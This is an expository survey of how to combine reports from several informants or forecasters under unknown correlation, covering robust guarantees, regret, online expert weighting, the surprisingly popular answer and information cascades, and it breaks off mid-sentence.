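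In the table, the odds of Covid are 5 to 1 for patients with only a cough, 1 to 1 for patients with both symptoms, and 1 to 5 for patients with only a fever. The observer should treat the first two groups and not the third, so she treats exactly the patients who cough.

### Decisions with several parts

Suppose there is also a second drug, worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient, and a patient who takes both drugs gets the sum of the two payoffs. If the observer uses only the cough for both decisions, she earns 8.5 from the Covid drug and 6.5 from the flu drug, or 15 in total. Using only the fever also earns 15. But she can guarantee 17 by giving the Covid drug to patients who cough and the flu drug to patients with a fever. The correlation doesn't affect this total, because each drug's expected payoff depends on only one symptom.

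This strategy prescribes no drug for a patient with neither symptom, although taking both drugs would be worth 10 whichever disease the patient had. Under the least favourable correlation there are no such patients, so the mistake does not lower the guarantee. Correcting it keeps the guarantee at 17 and raises the payoff to 17.5 if the symptoms are independent. An observer who assumed independence would also choose the corrected strategy, so in this example being cautious does not lower the payoff when the symptoms are independent.

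The source that is best on its own can add nothing when the observer also has the others. Suppose 72 percent of Covid patients and 28 percent of flu patients have a headache. An observer who uses only headaches earns 8 for each drug, or 16 in total, which is more than she would earn using only the cough or only the fever. But the cough is better for the Covid drug and the fever is better for the flu drug, so an observer who has both can ignore headaches without lowering her guarantee.

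De Oliveira and colleagues show that any decision with two states splits up in a similar way. Suppose the observer must choose one of three treatments:

| | Conservative | Intermediate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for Covid | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Payoff for flu | 0 | −20 | −50 |

Moving from the conservative to the intermediate treatment changes the payoffs by 30 and −20. This is the decision about the Covid drug, so the cough is the best guide. Moving from the intermediate to the aggressive treatment changes the payoffs by 20 and −30, and the fever is the best guide. The observer should take the first step if the patient coughs and the second if the patient has no fever. Patients with only a cough therefore get the aggressive treatment, those with only a fever get the conservative one, and those with both symptoms get the intermediate one.

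For patients with neither symptom, the observer would, under the rule, take the second step without the first. That isn't possible, but its payoffs would be 20 and −30, and the intermediate treatment is better for both diseases, so she uses that instead. These choices guarantee her 8.5 from the first step and 3.5 from the second, a total of 12, compared with 10 from using either symptom alone.

With |A| actions there are |A| − 1 steps, so the observer needs at most |A| − 1 sources. If she has three treatments to choose from and a hundred sources, she can achieve the best guarantee with two of the sources. An additional source raises the guarantee only if it is strictly the best at one of the steps. Multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand would not change which sources she uses, whereas an observer who ignored sources because consulting them took effort would consult more as the stakes rose.

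Sometimes the observer has to randomise to get the best guarantee. Suppose the intermediate treatment's payoffs are 3 and −2 and the aggressive treatment's are 7 and −8. The best guarantee is then 1.55, which the observer can get by tossing a fair coin between these two treatments for patients with neither symptom. Always giving those patients the same treatment guarantees at most 1.5.

### More than two states

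With three states, the observer may need two sources even for a yes-or-no decision. De Oliveira and colleagues give an example in which one source reveals whether the state is 3 and another reveals whether it is 1. Acting is worth 1 in states 1 and 3 and −0.9 in state 2. These payoffs already include the prior probabilities, so they can be added. With either source alone, acting is always the better choice, and the observer's expected payoff is 1 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.1. With both sources, she knows the state, avoids acting in state 2 and gets 2. She can be sure of this because the state determines each source's signal, so there is no correlation to be uncertain about.

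The two-state proof fails with more than two states because there may be no single correlation that is least favourable for every decision. But the observer can still break her decision into parts, assign each part to the source that is best for it and add up the guarantees. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that the best such division achieves the highest possible guarantee.

They describe a decision by its *value function*, which gives the expected payoff of the best action at each belief. Its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at edges and corners. They list the function's values at the corners and calculate what the best single source would earn for every such list. The best guarantee is given by the smallest concave function that is never below these payoffs. The observer needs at most as many sources as there are corners at beliefs that leave some uncertainty about the state. With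 two states, there is one such corner for each step between neighbouring actions, so the limit is again |A| − 1.

### What the observer needs to hear

The observer may hear only the informants' conclusions, without seeing their evidence. If each informant reports a probability for every state, the observer's best guarantee is the same as if she had seen the evidence, because a single informant's evidence is no more informative about the state than the belief it leads to.

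With two states, hearing only the informants' recommendations is also enough. In the example with three treatments, an informant who knew only about the cough would recommend the aggressive treatment for patients who cough and the conservative one for the rest. One who knew only about the fever would recommend the aggressive treatment for patients without a fever and the conservative one for the rest. The observer should follow them when they agree and choose the intermediate treatment, which neither ever recommends, when they disagree. This guarantees her 12, the same as if she had seen the symptoms herself.

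With three states, recommendations may not be enough. In the example above, both informants would recommend acting no matter what they saw, so the observer would learn nothing from them and earn 1.1 instead of 2.

These results concern only the guarantee. An observer who knows that her informants are independent can lose a lot by hearing recommendations instead of beliefs. But with two states and two actions, the cautious observer loses nothing, because she would follow only one informant in either case.

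De Oliveira and colleagues also show that, with two states, some robustly optimal strategy always stays within the range of the recommendations. If every informant recommends the low dose of a drug, an observer using this strategy gives the low dose, whereas Sobel's group, which had independent signals, switched to the full dose.

### Judging by regret

*Regret* is the difference between what the observer earns and what someone who knew the correlation would have earned with the same signals. Unlike a guarantee, it includes what she misses when the correlation is favourable. The aim is to keep the largest possible regret small.

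This changes the best rule for the single drug. The cough rule's largest regret is 1.5, which occurs when a tenth of Covid patients and no flu patients have neither symptom. The rule based on independence has a largest regret of 1. The observer can reduce the largest regret to 0.6, the lowest possible, by treating everyone who coughs and a random 60 percent of the patients with neither symptom.

| Rule for the Covid drug | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff if independent | Largest regret |
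|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients who cough | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Also treat all patients with neither symptom | 7.5 | 8.75 | 1.0 |
| Also treat 60% of patients with neither symptom | 7.9 | 8.65 | 0.6 |

For large groups of equally good informants, the two criteria lead to the same rule. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*, study an observer who knows the prior and the informants' accuracy but sees only how many of them recommend each of two actions. Under the *random dictator* rule, the observer follows one informant chosen at random, so if 70 percent recommend a project, the observer goes ahead with probability 0.7. This rule gives the best guarantee because, when all informants are equally good, following any of them amounts to following the best one. With enough informants, it is also the only rule that minimises the largest regret.

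A majority vote has a higher worst-case regret than following a random informant. Suppose there are very many informants, and each is right 60 percent of the time in either state. If slightly more than half of them are wrong in some cases and none are wrong in the rest, the majority is wrong nearly 80 percent of the time. Someone who knew this pattern would go against every narrow majority and never make a mistake, so the majority rule's regret can be nearly 0.8. A random informant is right 60 percent of the time under any correlation, so the regret from following one cannot exceed 0.4.

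The result about regret can fail for small groups, including some groups of two. It also depends on the informants being equally good, and the two symptoms are not equally good informants for the Covid drug.

### Knowing nothing about the informants

An observer might know even less. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) begins with three forecasts that put the chance of rain on the same day at 60, 77 and 90 percent. The observer has to combine the reported probabilities into one forecast without knowing the prior or how good the forecasters are. Her regret is how much her expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows everything about the forecasters and sees all their evidence. It equals the average squared distance between her forecast and that person's.

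The observer can keep her regret to at most 1/4 by always saying 50 percent. If the forecasters' evidence can be related in any way, she cannot guarantee a lower regret. The proof uses the two private coin flips from the section on belief reports, where both forecasters always say 50 percent but their combined evidence settles the question. Arieli and colleagues show that the limit remains 1/4 when the benchmark is someone who knows how the evidence is related but hears only the reports. This answers the possible objection that the first benchmark is unfair because nobody could recover the answer from two reports of 50 percent.

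The limit falls sharply if one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more, even if the observer can't tell which one does. Averaging the two forecasts then has a largest regret of 0.0625. This happens when one forecaster knows the answer and the other says 50 percent, which leaves the average 25 points from the truth. Following the more extreme forecast can be worse. Suppose the less informed forecaster says 20 percent and the better informed one, with more evidence, says 70 percent. The observer would then follow the less informed one. In one example this mistake happens two times in seven, for a regret of about 0.071. The best rule gives more weight to forecasts nearer 0 or 1 without ignoring the others, and its largest regret is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. That corresponds to a typical distance of 15 percentage points from the ideal forecast, compared with 50 points for a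 regret of 1/4.

Conditional independence helps about as much. An observer who knew the prior could combine two conditionally independent forecasts perfectly by adding their log-likelihood ratios. Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior, which keeps regret to at most 0.0260. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer search to find a rule that keeps regret to at most 0.0226, when no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. The paper also gives an example of the error that not knowing the prior can cause. If the prior chance of rain is 30 percent and two conditionally independent forecasters both say 50 percent, the right answer is 70 percent. Averaging the forecasts gives 50 percent, and so does using that average as the prior.

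With many independent forecasters and an unknown prior, the best possible regret goes back up towards 1/4, because the reports can be ambiguous however many there are. Suppose half of a very large number of forecasters say 25 percent and half say 75 percent. If the prior was 37.5 percent, it is going to rain, because without rain only a tenth of them would have said 75 percent. If the prior was 62.5 percent, it will stay dry, because with rain nine-tenths of them would have said 75 percent. An observer can therefore be certain of the answer if they know the prior, but can't tell otherwise.

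All these results assume that perfect evidence would bring the forecast to 0 or 100 percent. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) drop this assumption in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*. In their model, the state might be a weather pattern that brings rain 20 percent or 60 percent of the time, and the observer doesn't know these figures. If two independent forecasts are both 60 percent, that might already be the highest forecast any evidence could justify, and a higher combined forecast would then be a mistake. For two conditionally independent forecasters, they find a rule based on the forecasts' log-odds whose largest regret is 0.0255, and prove that no rule can get below about 0.0234.

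Chen and colleagues also consider an observer who knows how often each forecaster gives each forecast. If she also knows that one forecaster has all the other's evidence, she can work out which one and follow that forecaster with no regret. But if the forecasters' evidence can be related in any way, the limit is still 1/4. The two coin flips show why. When a forecaster always says 50 percent, the observer can't tell from that record whether his evidence would be valuable in combination with someone else's. De Oliveira and colleagues' observer also knows how good each source is. She has the best possible guarantee but may still miss nearly everything she could have learned from her sources together.

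### How cautious to be

An observer with good reason to think that her informants are nearly independent can give up a lot of accuracy by insisting on a guarantee that holds under every possible correlation. A majority of 101 independent informants who are each right 60 percent of the time is right about 98 percent of the time, while an observer who insists on the guarantee is right 60 percent of the time.

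The observer could instead assign probabilities to the possible correlations. For the Covid drug, treating patients with neither symptom is then worth 15 times the expected value of *x* minus 10 times the expected value of *y*. If she has no reason to expect either share to be larger, she should treat these patients. She should follow the cough alone only if she expects *y* to be more than one and a half times *x*. A guarantee makes more sense if she doesn't trust any such estimate or if a bad outcome would be especially harmful.

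Guo and colleagues numerically compare three criteria for two conditionally independent forecasters. Minimising the largest regret gives lower errors across a wide range of cases than minimising the largest error or the largest ratio to the ideal error, two criteria that depend on only a few extreme cases. This is evidence against judging a rule by its worst result alone, but the comparison covers probability forecasts, not choices such as whether to treat.

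Another option is to limit how strong the correlation can be. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin do this in work on combining forecasts. In the drug example, the separate studies are consistent with any correlation between the two symptoms from about −0.33 to 0.33 within each disease. If the observer could be sure that the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.06 for both diseases, treating patients with neither symptom would always raise the average payoff, and the rule based on independence would have the better guarantee. A joint study could therefore make the second symptom useful without measuring the correlation exactly.

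The observer may also know how some of her sources are related. Suppose she knows that the three doctors who are right 70, 65 and 65 percent of the time are independent of one another, but not how their mistakes are related to those of a specialist who is right 72 percent of the time. She can treat the three doctors as a single source, whose majority opinion is right 74.1 percent of the time, and follow it over the specialist. If the specialist were right 75 percent of the time, the observer would do better to follow the specialist. This method works when the sources divide into separate groups with known correlations. It does not work when the groups overlap, for example when she knows how the first source is related to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third.

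Knowing why informants are correlated may not help. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that if the observer learns that all her financial advisers rely on the same data set and have no other connection, she still can't rule out any correlation. The shared data could contain everything that determines the advisers' reports, and any correlation could arise in that way.

If she is also unsure how good each source is, the main result still holds for two states and two actions. She works out the lowest payoff each source could have on its own, given everything she considers possible, and follows the source for which this figure is highest. (The proof assumes that if she considers two descriptions of a source possible, she also considers any mixture of them possible.)

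People may actually be this cautious. De Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment by Epstein and Halevy that found aversion to ambiguous correlation. They also cite a finding that only 16.1 percent of patients sought a second opinion about their cancer treatment. That fits a desire for robust decisions, but the patients might also have been short of time, worried about offending their doctor or satisfied with the first opinion.

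### Before or after seeing the reports

So far the observer has chosen a complete strategy in advance and considered one worst-case correlation for all patients. She could instead wait until she sees a patient's symptoms and then consider the worst case for that patient, as in Levy and Razin's approach.

For the single drug, both approaches lead to treating exactly the patients who cough. The probability of Covid is at least 44 percent for a patient with both symptoms and at least 80 percent for a patient with only a cough, so treatment is worthwhile for both under any correlation. It is at most 20 percent for a patient with only a fever. For a patient with neither symptom it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and an observer who plans for the worst case will not treat.

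The approaches differ for the choice among three treatments. An observer whose patient has neither symptom will worry that the patient has flu, in which case the intermediate treatment has a payoff of −20. She will therefore choose the conservative treatment, which has a payoff of zero for both diseases. Her choices for all other patients do not change. But this one change lowers the guarantee for the whole population from 12 to 11. If a tenth of Covid patients and no flu patients have neither symptom, then the patients with neither symptom all have Covid, and she withholds a useful treatment from them.

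The intermediate treatment is safe as part of a strategy because the worst cases for different patients cannot all occur together. If a tenth of flu patients have neither symptom, the intermediate treatment harms them. But only a tenth of flu patients have no fever, so no flu patient then has a cough without a fever, and the aggressive treatment harms nobody. The average payoff is then at least 12.5. An observer who considers one patient at a time counts the first harm but misses that it rules out the second.

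De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that choosing in advance suits an organisation writing guidelines for a whole population, and that choosing afterwards may suit someone facing a single case. A doctor following such a guideline may therefore want to depart from it when she sees a patient with neither symptom, even if she has the same information and aims as the people who wrote it.

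## Learning whom to trust from track records and from predictions about others

An observer who does not know how good her informants are may have a record of past cases, with each informant's report and the outcome. She could use it to pick the best informant, to estimate a weight for each one, or to learn what every possible combination of reports means. The more she tries to learn, the more past cases she needs.

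### How many past cases it takes

Chen and Lin (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, calculate how many cases an observer needs to learn a nearly ideal way of combining reports. In their model, *n* informants each report the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as rain tomorrow. Each informant sees one of *m* possible signals and reports the correct probability given that signal. The observer wants a rule whose forecasts have an expected squared distance of at most ε from the best forecasts possible from the same reports. With ε = 0.01, for example, the rule's forecasts would typically be within 10 percentage points of the best ones.

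If the signals of *n* informants, each with *m* possible values, can be related in any way, the number of cases she needs is at least on the order of *m*ⁿ⁻²/ε and at most on the order of *m*ⁿ/ε². Each additional informant therefore multiplies the number of cases needed by about *m*. Ten informants with four possible signals each can produce more than a million combinations of reports, and a combination may mean something that the separate reports do not suggest.

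Chen and Lin's proof shows why there is no shortcut. Suppose that rain and no rain are equally likely, that all *m*ⁿ combinations are equally common when it stays dry, and that combination *s* has probability *D*(*s*) when it rains. By Bayes' rule, the right forecast *f*(*s*) satisfies

*D*(*s*) = (1/*m*ⁿ) × *f*(*s*)/(1 − *f*(*s*)).

Anyone who knew the right forecast for every combination of reports could calculate how often each combination occurs. Learning to combine the reports is therefore about as hard as learning the whole joint distribution, and the number of cases needed grows with the number of combinations.

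Conditional independence makes the problem far easier, because the observer then needs only on the order of 1/ε² cases, apart from a logarithmic factor, however many informants or signals there are. She already knows to combine the reports by adding their log-likelihood ratios, and the only unknown is the prior. She has to subtract the prior log-odds from every report and add them back once, which multiplies any error in them by *n* − 1 and could otherwise make larger groups need more cases. Chen and Lin avoid this need by having her choose the value of the prior that would have given the best forecasts in the past cases. Her forecasts then only have to be accurate on average, not for every possible combination of reports.

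Picking the best informant is also fairly easy, even if the informants' errors are correlated. By a standard bound, about 1,200 past cases are enough to estimate the accuracies of all ten informants in a group to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. A hundred informants require only about 1,700. But many observers have much less data. Chen and Lin list four well-known studies of combined forecasts that had between 24 and 100 cases.

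### When estimated weights do worse than equal ones

Consider again the patient whose three doctors are right 90, 70 and 60 percent of the time and make mistakes independently. Suppose she doesn't know these figures, only how many of five earlier patients each doctor diagnosed correctly. If she follows the doctor with the best record, breaking ties at random, she will choose the 90 percent doctor only about 70 percent of the time.

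| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow the doctor who is really best | 90.0% |
| Simple majority | 83.4% |
| Follow the doctor with the best record | 83.1% |
| Weighted vote with estimated weights | 82.8% |

With records of five earlier patients, the weighted vote does slightly worse than the other two methods, although it is the most sophisticated of the three. With records of twenty, she would be right about 89 percent of the time if she followed the doctor with the best record, much more often than if she followed a simple majority.

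The estimated weights in the table come from a formula in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. The obvious method would be to put each doctor's past success rate into the log-odds formula for the optimal weights. But a doctor with five correct diagnoses out of five would then get an infinite weight, and at least one of these three doctors has a perfect record 69 percent of the time. The formula avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. A doctor with *k* correct diagnoses out of *M* gets the weight

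ln((*k* + 1)/(*M* − *k* + 1)).

This weight is the best possible for an observer who initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. It isn't the best for these doctors, each of whom is right more than half the time, because an unlucky run of wrong answers sometimes leads the observer to count a doctor's opinion as evidence for the opposite side.

A cruder method weights each informant by their past success rate minus one half. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* simulated five informants whose accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and found that the obvious method needed about 60 past cases per informant to overtake the crude one. In another simulation, with accuracies chosen to make the crude method perform badly, the obvious method needed about 13.

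The same problem affects averages of numerical estimates. Suppose that *n* informants have unbiased, normally distributed errors, and that an observer uses the weights that would have given the smallest squared error over *T* past cases. The weights have to add up to one, so she has *n* − 1 numbers to estimate. Her expected squared error in the next case is

(error with the best weights) × (*T* − 1)/(*T* − *n*).

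If five economists have an error variance of 1, five have a variance of 2, and all their errors are independent, the plain average of their ten forecasts has a mean squared error of 0.150. The best weights would reduce it to 0.133.

| Past cases | Mean squared error with estimated weights |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.17 |
| 82 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.14 |

With eleven past cases, the observer would do better to follow one of the better economists and ignore the other nine. She needs more than 82 cases to beat the plain average. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from estimating correlations. If she knew that the errors were independent, she would need to estimate only ten variances, and with twenty cases she would do about as well as the plain average.

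Forecasters have long noticed that equal weights are hard to beat. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits James Stock and Mark Watson with naming this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. The usual explanation is error in estimating the weights, but this works only if the possible gain from better weights is small. The review cites work by Elliott showing that it often is. For the ten economists, the possible gain is 11 percent.

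Estimated weights may be better than equal weights even when a study finds no benefit from them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy generally cannot distinguish between the two, because variability in the underlying forecasts can hide even large differences due to the weights.

An observer who has some idea of who is better can compromise with moderately unequal weights. For independent, unbiased estimates, *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* proves that weights beat the plain average if they rank the informants correctly and do not exaggerate the ratios between them. This also holds if all the informants share the same bias. Even when informants are equally accurate, equal weights may not be best. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the best fixed weights then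 maximise the expected disagreement among the forecasts, so an informant who tends to repeat the others should get less weight.

### Keeping up with the best informant

Past records are useful only if the future resembles the past. In a field called *prediction with expert advice*, computer scientists have studied what an observer can achieve without that assumption. The observer faces *T* cases in turn. For each, she hears from *N* informants, makes a forecast and then learns the outcome. The outcome determines a loss between 0 and 1 for her and for each informant. The informants can be good or bad, copy one another or change over time. An opponent could even choose the outcomes to make her forecasts wrong.

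Her *regret* is her total loss minus that of the informant who turns out to have the smallest total. In this field, regret is not measured against an all-knowing aggregator. The best informant in hindsight is a harder standard to meet than the informant who was best in expectation, whose total is, on average, at least as high.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes a simple method for yes-or-no advice. Every informant starts with a weight of 1. The observer follows the side with more total weight, and after each case she multiplies each wrong informant's weight by 1 − ε.

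This works reasonably well, but an opponent can exploit it. Suppose that one informant always says yes, another always says no, and the truth is always the opposite of what the observer chooses. She is wrong every time, while one of the informants is wrong no more than half the time. She can protect herself by averaging the forecasts, if probabilities are allowed, or by choosing at random. The standard method, which *MetaCURL* (2024) sets out, has four steps:

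1. Give every informant a weight of 1.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the informants' forecasts.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each informant's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that controls how fast the weights change.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next case.

If the loss is a convex function of the forecast, as squared error is, then the observer's regret is at most

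(ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this bound from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. To prove it, we can follow the total weight. It starts at *N*, and it ends no lower than the best informant's own weight, e^(−η*L*\*), where *L*\* is that informant's total loss. In each round, it falls to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value, where ℓ is the observer's loss. If her total loss is *L*, then

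e^(−η*L*\*) ≤ *N* × e^(−η*L* + *T*η²/8),

and taking logarithms gives the bound. A large loss for the observer means that informants with a lot of weight did badly, so the total weight shrinks quickly. It can't shrink much if one informant keeps doing well.

The bound is lowest when η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), which gives

regret ≤ √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

With ten informants, the bound is 10.7 for 100 cases, or about 0.11 per case, and 107 for 10,000 cases, or about 0.01 per case. Adding useless informants raises the bound slowly, because it depends on the number of informants only through its logarithm. For 10,000 cases, increasing the number of informants from ten to a thousand raises the bound from 107 to 186.

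An observer who must answer yes or no can follow one informant at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives the same bound for her expected number of extra mistakes. If she doesn't know how many cases there will be, she can reduce η as she goes. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves that her regret is then at most √(*T* ln *N*), a bound about 41 percent higher than when she knows the number of cases.

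### A constant shortfall for squared loss

For probability forecasts and squared loss, the observer can do much better. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2021) explains a method by Vladimir Vovk that keeps her total regret to at most (ln *N*)/2, where *N* is the number of informants, however many cases there are. With ten informants, this limit is about 1.15.

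The method uses the same weights with η = 2, but it doesn't forecast their weighted average. Let *v*ᵢ be informant *i*'s share of the total weight and *f*ᵢ her forecast. The observer forecasts

1/2 − (1/4) ln[Σ *v*ᵢe^(−2*f*ᵢ²) / Σ *v*ᵢe^(−2(1 − *f*ᵢ)²)].

If an informant with 80 percent of the weight says 90 percent and another with 20 percent says 30 percent, the weighted average is 78 percent and this formula gives 74 percent. It guarantees that, whether or not the event happens, her loss is at most

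−(1/2) ln Σ *v*ᵢe^(−2 × loss of *i*).

When we add this up over all the cases, the intermediate weights cancel, so her total loss is at most −(1/2) ln of the average of e^(−2*L*ᵢ), where *L*ᵢ is informant *i*'s total loss. The best informant, with total loss *L*\*, contributes e^(−2*L*\*)/*N* to that average, so her total is at most *L*\* + (ln *N*)/2. If she uses the plain weighted average instead, she needs η = 1/2 or less, and the term added to *L*\* becomes 2 ln *N*, or about 4.6 for ten informants.

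### When the observer beats the best informant

Under these guarantees, the observer will do almost as well as the best informant, but not necessarily better. The guarantees hold for every sequence of reports and outcomes, including those where no gain over the best informant is possible, such as when all the informants give the same forecasts or one of them is always right.

The observer can gain from combining reports if informants of similar quality make different mistakes. Suppose two forecasters take turns knowing the answer, and each says 50 percent on the days they don't know it. Each has an average squared loss of 0.125, or 125 over 1,000 days. Their weights stay nearly equal, so the weighted average is always about 26 percentage points from the truth, and the observer's total loss is only about 67. Someone who noticed the pattern could do better still, by following the forecaster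 who knew the answer each day.

She can also make a gain more likely by treating a rule for combining the reports as another informant. Suppose she adds the plain average of her ten informants as an eleventh. Her total squared loss will then exceed that of the plain average by at most (ln 11)/2, or 1.2. If the plain average beats the best informant by 0.01 per case, she is sure to be ahead of the best informant after 120 cases. She can therefore try out a few combining rules with little added loss. But learning the best possible rule can take an enormous number of cases, as Chen and Lin's bound shows, because there are so many rules to choose from.

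Combining reports can also help when informants specialise. V'yugin and Trunov forecast electricity consumption with methods that each suit particular seasons or times of day. Each forecast comes with a confidence between 0 and 1 that determines how much it counts. The observer's total excess loss relative to any one specialist, weighted by that specialist's confidence, is at most (ln *N*)/η. If one specialist covers the winter and another the summer, she can nearly match each in its own season, and so beat both over the whole year if each is poor in the other's season.

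### The surprisingly popular answer

An observer may face a question with no past cases. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each informant for an answer and for a *second-order report*, a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The observer then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect to be in the minority. The predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

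Weighting the votes by confidence may not solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove this with models of two questions that have identical votes and confidences but different right answers. One question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share who vote yes if yes is right | 20/21 | 2/3 |
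| Share who vote yes if no is right | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share who vote yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

A yes voter on Philadelphia thinks there is a 2/3 chance that yes is right, and so expects a share of (2/3)(20/21) + (1/3)(2/3) = 6/7 to vote yes. A no voter expects 5/7. Since two-thirds of people vote yes, the average prediction is 17/21, or 81 percent, well above the actual 67 percent.

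The rule works because the right answer always gets a larger share of the votes than it would if it were wrong. Each person's prediction of that share is a weighted average of these two shares, so the average prediction for the right answer is too low. An observer who knew both shares could find the right answer from the votes alone, and one who doesn't know them can use the predictions instead.

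In the Philadelphia model, one person's yes-or-no answer is right 69 percent of the time, averaged over both possible states. The majority of a very large crowd always says yes and is right only 58 percent of the time, but the crowd's surprisingly popular answer is always right.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of informants with conditionally independent signals, who all know the prior and how often each signal occurs in each state. The rule still works if people predict the vote only for the state they think more likely. If some people find the prediction too hard and guess 50 percent, the result moves closer to that of a majority vote.

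Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall, including 48 percent fewer on state capitals and 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. For artworks, it was only about as good as the best individuals in each group at telling expensive works from cheap ones.

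Later models use second-order reports in other ways. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) allows for noise in people's predictions and estimates each person's expertise when they answer many questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) studies how to combine answers from several language models, using predictions calculated from how their answers tend to go together. In its model, the surprisingly popular rule is less accurate on average than majority voting, and a modified rule is more accurate than both. The modified rule uses the predictions each language model would have implied by giving a different answer.

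### Only two informants

Second-order reports are much less useful with only two informants. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) gives the example of a company whose two marketing experts disagree about whether to launch a product now. The first recommends launching and puts the chance that the second will agree at 40 percent. The second recommends waiting and puts the chance that the first will recommend launching at 20 percent. Their average prediction is 30 percent support for launching, but actual support is 50 percent, so launching is surprisingly popular.

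Pan and colleagues measure how much less often an observer is right, in the worst case, than someone who sees both signals and knows how they are related. If the signals can be related in any way, this gap can reach 50 percentage points under any rule, with or without predictions. Always following the first expert keeps the gap from exceeding 50 points.

| Informants with conditionally independent signals | Smallest possible gap without predictions | With predictions |
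|---|---|---|
| Any quality, no randomising | 50 points | 33.3 points |
| Any quality, randomising allowed | 25 points | 25 points |
| Equal quality, randomising allowed | 17.2 points | 17.2 points |
| Equal quality, advice always depends on the signal, randomising allowed | 17.2 points | between 16.7 and 16.7 points, to one decimal |

In the last row, the best rule Pan and colleagues found has a gap of 16.73 points, and they prove that no rule can have a gap below 16.67. Predictions therefore reduce the gap by less than half a point.

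The surprisingly popular rule achieves the 33.3 points in the first row. But an observer who ignores the predictions and tosses a coin whenever the experts disagree can keep the gap to 25 points. If the experts are equally good, the surprisingly popular rule can still fall 33.3 points short, while following either expert falls at most 17.2 points short.

To see why predictions cannot improve on the coin, suppose that one expert knows the answer and the other has an almost worthless signal and recommends each option half the time. Each expects the other to recommend launching with a probability of about 50 percent. They disagree in half of all cases, and the observer cannot tell from their reports which of them knows the answer. If she tosses a coin, she is wrong in half of these disagreements, or a quarter of all cases. If she knew which expert was better, she could follow that one and always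 be right.

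## Informants who have watched one another

Informants often see what others chose before making their own choices. A doctor may have read a colleague's notes before examining the patient, and a diner may choose the restaurant that already has a queue. Their choices then partly repeat evidence the observer has already counted, even if each informant also has an independent private signal. The observer has to work out how much new evidence, if any, each further choice adds.

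### How a cascade starts

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which people act one after another. In a simple version from the review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a new product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has a conditionally independent private signal that is right with probability *p* > 1/2. Each person sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them, and then adopts or rejects the product. Everyone wants only to choose correctly, and anyone who thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad tosses a coin.

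Ann goes first and follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. Suppose she adopts. Bob goes second. If his signal is also good, he adopts. If it is bad, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin. He therefore adopts with probability (1 + *p*)/2 if the product is good and (2 − *p*)/2 if it is bad. With *p* = 0.7, the likelihood ratio is 7/3, or 2.33, for Ann's adoption and 1.7/1.3, or 1.31, for Bob's.

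Carol goes third. If the first two have both adopted the product, their choices put the odds that it is good at 2.33 × 1.31, or 3.05 to 1. A bad signal of her own would only reduce these odds to 1.31 to 1, so she adopts whatever her signal is.

An observer learns nothing from seeing Carol adopt, because she would have adopted in either state. The likelihood ratio of her choice is 1, so it adds zero to the observer's log-odds. The fourth person is then in Carol's position and also adopts, as does everyone after that. This is an *information cascade*, in which people's choices no longer depend on their private signals. It produces a *herd*, in which everyone from some point on makes the same choice.

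If Ann and Bob had chosen differently from each other, their choices would have cancelled out, and Carol would have been in the same position as Ann. With *p* = 0.7, a cascade starts after the first two people 79 percent of the time. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is less than one in a thousand.

### What a herd is worth

If the product is good, the first two people both adopt with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2 and both reject with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Otherwise the process starts afresh with the next two. The herd therefore makes the right choice with probability

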